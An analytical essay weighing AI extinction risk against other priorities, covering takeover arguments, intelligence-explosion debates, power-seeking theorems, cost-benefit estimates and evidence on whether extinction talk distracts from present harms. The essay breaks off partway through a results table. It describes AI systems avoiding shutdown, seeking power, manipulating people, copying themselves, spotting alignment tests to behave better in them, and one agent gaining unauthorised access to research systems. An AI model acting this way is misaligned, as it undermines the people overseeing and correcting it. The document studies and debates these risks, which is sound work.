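In decision theory, fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweigh a near-certain but smaller benefit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view and acknowledge that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

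Their first reply is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Most people would give up a certainty of saving ten lives for a 99% chance of saving a hundred. If each further trade again multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, it looks as good as the one before, but after 2,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is less than 1 in 500 million. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades leading to it, even though that trade offers ten times the benefit for a slightly lower chance.

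A 1 in 100,000 chance may also be too large to ignore. People wear seat belts even though their chance of dying on a single journey is smaller than that. By the same figures, a single $10,000 donation has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. But under a rule that ignored chances that small, each of 100,000 donors should keep their money, even if their donations together would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it.

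Giving together doesn't raise the other small probabilities in the argument. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, far more than all smaller futures combined. More donors can raise the chance that a safety project succeeds, but not the chance that the galaxy is habitable or that simulated people would be conscious.

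## Is a takeover by machines as likely as the ranking requires?

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI is a substantial probability. The usual argument for such a high figure is that machines with the wrong goals would take power from people and keep it. Many of the best-known objections to that argument predate 2026 and were made when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

### The argument

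MIRI gives the argument at full strength in *The Problem*. With one step added from Bostrom, it goes like this:

1. AI will not stop at human ability, and it may leave people behind quickly once it can improve itself.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals, steering towards some outcome and finding ways round obstacles.
3. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence", because very different aims lead to the same useful means.
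4. Its goals will be wrong, because present methods don't let developers reliably give it the ones they intend.
5. People will not be able to stop it.

MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe.

All five links have to hold. If they are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 63% for the whole chain to reach 1 in 10, but only about 25% to match Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war or climate change. Critics who want to move AI down the ranking therefore have to do more than show that the story is uncertain.

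### Will AI pass human ability?

MIRI's case for the first link starts from hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also points to the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. But Go is an unusually easy case because, unlike most real problems, it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from huge numbers of games against itself.

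The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. When Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in autumn 2026, Pinker declined but set out four arguments in the magazine Quillette. The first is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

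Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument relies only on the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If later models keep improving, they will eventually surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off but sees no reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

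Alexander also reviews Pinker's past claims about AI. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that they couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. Pinker was wrong about where progress would stall, but his point about experiment still holds, because even a brilliant machine can't deduce how a new virus will spread or whether a new chip factory will work without running trials, which take time.

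Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens his answer with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment, makes the world rich, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published, though their median dates were later. If the date passes uneventfully, that will count against their timetable, but much less against the general argument, which doesn't depend on biological weapons, a secret plan or any particular year.

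The best measurements of progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours. At that pace, ten more doublings would take three years and bring the horizon to about 14 years of full-time work.

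That extrapolation may well fail, but the trend so far holds up under uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

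METR's tests also lend some support to Pinker's picture of uneven ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can improve models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this works less well where success is hard to define. A machine planning a takeover would need judgement as well as technical skill.

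The time horizons also bear on the second link. A system that works through a task lasting a day has to keep track of its goal, notice mistakes and change its approach, so it is no longer plausible that AI will only ever answer questions. But pursuing an assigned task is different from having a lasting goal of one's own, and the takeover argument depends on something closer to a lasting goal.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, judges the whole chain by the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds that none of the required phenomena had appeared. He calls the models of the time "narrow" and argues that progress was getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. That comparison is misleading because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains on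 any such test shrink as models approach the top, however fast they improve at other things.

### How quickly could it happen?

The speed of AI improvement matters because a machine that quickly surpassed all others could act before people or rival systems could respond. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the further claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

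Bostrom's version of that claim uses a simple equation. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. Suppose the design effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

dI/dt = kI

where k is a constant, and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets something faster by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter:

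dI/dt = kI²

This curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was increasing. He also cites a 1960 model that fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

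He argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find, physical resources run short, and a single bottleneck can hold up an entire process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole procedure runs only ten times faster. AI researchers might think a thousand times faster than people and still have to wait for experiments, factories and power stations.

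One of Thorstad's arguments looks weaker now than when he made it. He says that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, and cites Elo ratings in chess and Go. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that grows exponentially, and said nobody had supplied a plausible one, but METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate.

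El Louadi calculated the "pretraining loss" of leading models from the growth in computing power and a published scaling law. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the further training that turns it into an assistant. The plotted line fell smoothly, which he took as direct evidence against an intelligence explosion, but a line calculated this way couldn't have shown a break even if there had been one.

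Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show that pretraining loss has begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

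The cause may be mundane. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Broader indexes of ability also show no matching break this year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

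None of this shows AI speeding up its own development. The closest thing to evidence of that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to Newsroom America, suggests that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

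*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival interpretation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-off boost from the same technique, Anthropic's speedup can be explained without AI improving AI.

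Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling more seriously. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. That depends on whether each round of improvement produces a larger one even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. A twofold gain rules out the strictest bottlenecks but not ones that appear later. A process with the tenfold ceiling in Thorstad's example could easily double in speed before reaching that ceiling.

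El Louadi's claim that nothing has accelerated is out of date, though Thorstad's doubts about a sustained explosion are still reasonable. The companies, however, now treat self-improvement as a real possibility. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

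### Why would a machine want to take over?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes after the third and fourth links, and here the sceptics are on firmer ground. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
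- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad do many things he wants to do, and he hopes his employer keeps paying him. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Seeking control of the whole world goes even further beyond wanting a salary. AI would take over only if it sought that much power, and he thinks the usual arguments establish at most that power would be useful to AI and that AI would seek some of it.

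A defender can answer that the third claim is stronger than the argument needs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. One such system would be enough if it were far stronger than everything else. But if AI improves gradually and many systems have similar abilities, the others could help stop the one that goes wrong. A defender who relies on the weaker claim therefore also has to argue that AI will improve fast enough for one system to get far ahead, or give a reason to expect many systems to fail together, as near-identical copies of one popular model might.

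Misalignment also comes in degrees. A machine that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea has the wrong goals, but nobody needs to fear it. A machine that attempted a takeover would have to give people so little weight that some other aim outweighed the ruin of humanity. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals. Researchers once rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. These were simple systems, and he thinks AI trained on nearly all of human writing is much less likely to misunderstand its instructions so badly.

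Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who fears misaligned AI, imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what a model would do, because an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Testing what a model would do is also getting harder. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than it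 would elsewhere.

OpenAI has also published reports of its own agents misbehaving. One, linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), describes unauthorised access to the company's research systems during a test in July. Such behaviour is evidence against the idea that a machine will keep human rules if it understands them. It fits Goal Pursuit well, since access is useful for many tasks. But breaking into a research system is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity, and it doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim.

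### The mathematics of keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. The best-known result, from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. To avoid assuming any particular goal, they shuffle a set of rewards among the states and determine which first move is best under most of the shuffles.

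Suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a building with four rooms and stay in whichever it likes. One of these five outcomes is worth more to it than any other. If the values are assigned at random, shutdown is best only one time in five, so the agent usually does better to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which moves that keep more options open are optimal under at least as many arrangements of the values as moves that close them off. They conjecture that capable agents would therefore tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

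Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. "Power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it. A reason to avoid shutdown is also not by itself a reason to disempower everybody. Disempowering everybody might even reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer agents left to deal with.

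He then applies the theorem to an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the building, so by the same theorem most shuffles favour going there. Either developers can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike, in which case we can learn little from counting states about what real agents will do.

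Thorstad's last objection is the most important. Shuffling an agent's rewards shows what it would do if it had different values, but training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the road. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't mean he helps her by chance.

The theorem alone therefore can't show that takeover is highly probable. Whether real training gives machines values as dependable as a decent person's is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle. MIRI's claim that present methods will produce the wrong goals needs evidence about those methods, and so does Thorstad's confidence that a superintelligence would prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

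### Could people stop it?

Many critics reply that a dangerous machine would have to get past people several times before it could hurt them. Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and would want to preserve them much as people want to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which societies would have many chances to reconsider on the way. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. (He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

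Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and divide the checkpoints into those before and after a superintelligence exists. They give little weight to the later ones because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It could also make power grids and banks so dependent on it that shutting it down would do great damage.

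Much of this follows from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Swoboda and colleagues adopt and take to include skill at persuasion and planning. If such a machine existed, they would probably be right. But if AI improves gradually, people will first encounter systems that are good at some of these skills and poor at others, and switching those off may work. Swoboda and colleagues show that people shouldn't rely on the last checkpoint, but they don't show that every earlier system would get past it.

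Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising but see two obstacles. The first is that developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, because abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody fully understands how the models work. Models have also been found to detect when they are being tested, which makes danger harder to recognise. The second obstacle is competition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would show more restraint with more money at stake.

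The outlook for cooperation has improved a little since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. The common limits are so far only a proposal, which any company can ignore.

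A related objection is that AI threatens people only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice, so governments should guard against those failings rather than against superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if "failing" covers every decision that leads to harm, the claim is true of any technology and therefore uninformative. If it means something narrower, people may still need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

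### What this does to the ranking

Thorstad has doubts about power-seeking by AI. If the main arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, he says, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. He also has doubts about an intelligence explosion. Without one, he argues, longtermists have to work harder to show that a machine could dominate the world, that it would be powerful enough to destroy humanity, and that the problem can't wait for better-informed successors.

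The last of these points is much weaker now than when Thorstad made it in 2024. He could reasonably worry then that safety research on existing systems would be useless by the time dangerous ones arrived. With time horizons doubling several times a year, delaying that research until a later generation of systems looks much riskier.

The other two still matter, but even if an argument falls short of proof, the risk may be substantial. Suppose the progress of 2026 persuades someone to give the first two links, superhuman ability and the pursuit of goals, a probability of 90% each. The remaining three then need about 50% each to reach Ord's 1 in 10, or about 35% each to match his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. A reader largely convinced by Thorstad might give them only 20% each. The chance of a takeover would then be about 0.65%, well below Ord's figure for pandemics but more than six times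 his figure for either nuclear war or climate change.

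## Would extinction from AI matter just as much without longtermism?

The main reply to the critics relies only on the deaths of people alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1% chance of AI killing everyone would mean 80 million deaths in expectation. This figure includes no future generations, digital people or settled galaxies, so someone who rejects everything longtermists believe about the far future still has to address it. Torres, who thinks extinction is bad mainly because of the harm to those who die, could consistently accept this argument. Some people who like longtermism prefer it to the longtermist argument.

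### Is longtermism needed at all?

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander argued to fellow effective altruists that people don't need to accept longtermism to worry about extinction from AI. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those estimates were right, unaligned AI might kill anyone who was under about 50 in 2022, along with "everyone you know". He thought that starting with the moral claims of people in the year 30,000 only gives listeners a philosophical premise to dispute.

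Alexander also looked for a decision that longtermism would change. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people now alive, and only a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. But Alexander had to assume that the poverty option was certain to work to make the two equal, and he doubted that such choices come up in practice. A good health charity could save about 7,000 lives with $30 million. To match that, a project to prevent extinction would have to cut the risk by one in a million, and he thought $30 million could probably cut it by much more.

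That depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that spending $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, saving a life this way would cost $12,500, about three times as much as saving one with bed nets. By these figures, someone who counts only people alive today should buy bed nets, while a longtermist should fund AI safety. The two are equally cost-effective when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%. Ord's estimate of 10% is far above that, but the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is only slightly above it.

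The danger also has to come soon if concern for people alive today is to be enough. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls longtermism "an impractical detour" because he fears that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Someone who expected the same catastrophe in 2150 would have to care about people not yet born, but that takes only ordinary concern for whoever is alive then, not the total view.

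### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate roads and pollution. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the same method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They propose a decade of American spending on biosecurity, nuclear safety and AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit in four steps:

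1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
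4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

The programme passes even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

The assumption that the programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is weakly supported. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which mostly restates the assumption. The case for the AI part of the programme is easier to accept. That part costs at most $10 billion, so by the same valuation it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

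In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) considers only the risk from AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than American GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

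Shulman and Thornley think strong longtermism would require too much of people alive today. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose almost any burden on the living to reduce the risk slightly. It might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government from office. Shulman and Thornley also doubt that the extra spending would achieve much, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to remove. If the risk is 1% and two measures would each halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

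Counting only the lives of people alive today does narrow the gap between AI and nuclear war, though. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, half his figure for AI, and Shulman and Thornley expect such a war to kill billions. A government that took Ord's numbers seriously but cared only about the living would still worry about AI, but it would pay much more attention to nuclear weapons than his ranking suggests.

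### Delay also costs lives

Considering only people alive today can also support taking larger risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside future generations and asks when superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

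In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they have 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who always has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

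The philosopher Huw Price also counts only the living but reaches a very different limit. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues from ordinary safety practice that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI. His bound does not account for the lives that AI might save, which Bostrom's result depends on.

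Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice only between building superintelligence now and never building it. In later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best waiting times when people discount future years of life at 3% a year:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
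| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study. He therefore tends to favour getting to that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

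In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued from the total view that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Counting only people alive today, the same cut saves 80 million lives in expectation. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, so the cut justifies waiting only about fifteen months. Ignoring the far future therefore removes the strongest reason to delay superintelligence.

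In a 2022 comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that people who became concerned about AI because it could endanger them might notice how much they also stood to gain from it, decide that the risk was worth taking, and become accelerationists.

However, Bostrom's figures overstate how many people would die during a short wait. He turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. At the actual death rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 2.6 years to about 13, or somewhat less allowing for the aging of today's population.

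### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of people, though not all eight billion, should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want, and expects that most would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. That prediction is a guess, but the model does leave out most of what people care about apart from the length and quality of lives.

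Häggström had already pointed out another problem with setting an acceptable level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI wipes out humanity. If every company applied that limit separately to every new model, Häggström warns, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact).

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the present-people standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. One commenter pointed out that, by the same present-people reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

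Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of people who die. The simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. One reader objected that the second bargain is monstrous but at least leaves survivors who could have children. Anyone who thinks the first is worse for that reason places some value on humanity continuing.

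Many people seem to think extinction is uniquely bad, especially when they consider the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. People who hold this view have a reason to be more cautious than Bostrom's model recommends, but they needn't accept a delay of ten million years.

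### Who else is worried

The best-known public statement of the danger doesn't mention future generations. In 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates among the signatories. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), many of the experts who signed were independent of the industry.

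The worry has since spread much further. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, whose theorists are unlikely to be effective altruists, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

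These signatures show that people with very different values can share the fear, though they aren't evidence about what a superintelligence would do, and some of the signatories may have got the idea from longtermists. Governments may not need to care about humanity at large to act on that fear. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), pausing becomes a self-interested state's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

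### What the reply leaves to the critics

Anyone who thinks extinction from AI is near and reasonably likely has reason to make preventing it a priority for the sake of people alive today. They can therefore reject some critics' argument that it need not be a priority because the total view is doubtful or digital people may never exist.

Doubts about the probability of an AI catastrophe matter more to someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today than to a longtermist. If the probability is 0.01%, and Greaves and MacAskill are right about how much $1 billion would reduce it, then reducing it costs $125,000 per life saved, about thirty times as much as bed nets.

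Critics say longtermists expect too much from aligned superintelligence. The same criticism applies to Bostrom's new argument, even though it leaves out the long term, because his case for accepting very high risks depends on people living for 1,400 years. A critic who expects an aligned superintelligence to bring only modest medical progress, or to serve mainly its owners, has good reason to reject those risks. An expected 80 million deaths would be a reason to act regardless of who profited from the warning, but the warning may still have drawn attention away from harms that AI already does.

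## Does talk of extinction make people care less about the harms AI does now?

The present harms that critics have in mind take many forms, and four cases from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of the range.

Many employers screen job applicants with software that can reject people before anyone has read their applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software firm Workday, and got none of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and the judge did not rule on whether they do. Such discrimination is hard to prove because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason.

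Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show a person naked or in a sexual pose, usually without consent. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million such images in 11 days. That estimate could be far off, but even a tenth of it would be 300,000 images.

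AI companies also depend on people who label data, grade a model's answers and filter out violent or abusive material, often for low pay. In 2025 the human rights group Equidem published interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia. Some described depression and post-traumatic stress after looking at such material daily. Interviews can't establish how common this is, and some interviewees were moderating social media, not training AI.

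Some people also confide in chatbots when they are in distress. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. A suicide seldom has a single cause, so it may never be clear how much the chatbot contributed.

None of these harms threatens human survival, and Ord's ranking of dangers has no place for any of them.

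### Three versions of the distraction claim

Critics who call extinction a distraction may mean any of these:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Governments and donors give extinction the money and the laws that present harms need.
3. Extinction becomes the standard for what counts as a serious problem, so harms that kill few people or none look trivial.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while ministers spend their time on superintelligence, and no survey of voters would show that. The claim about public worry is the easiest to test, because researchers can show people warnings of extinction and then ask how much they worry about the harms AI does now.

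### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

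In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

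The existential headlines did make people take catastrophe more seriously. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February, and by 0.25 points in June. If they also distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the differences from the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
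|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
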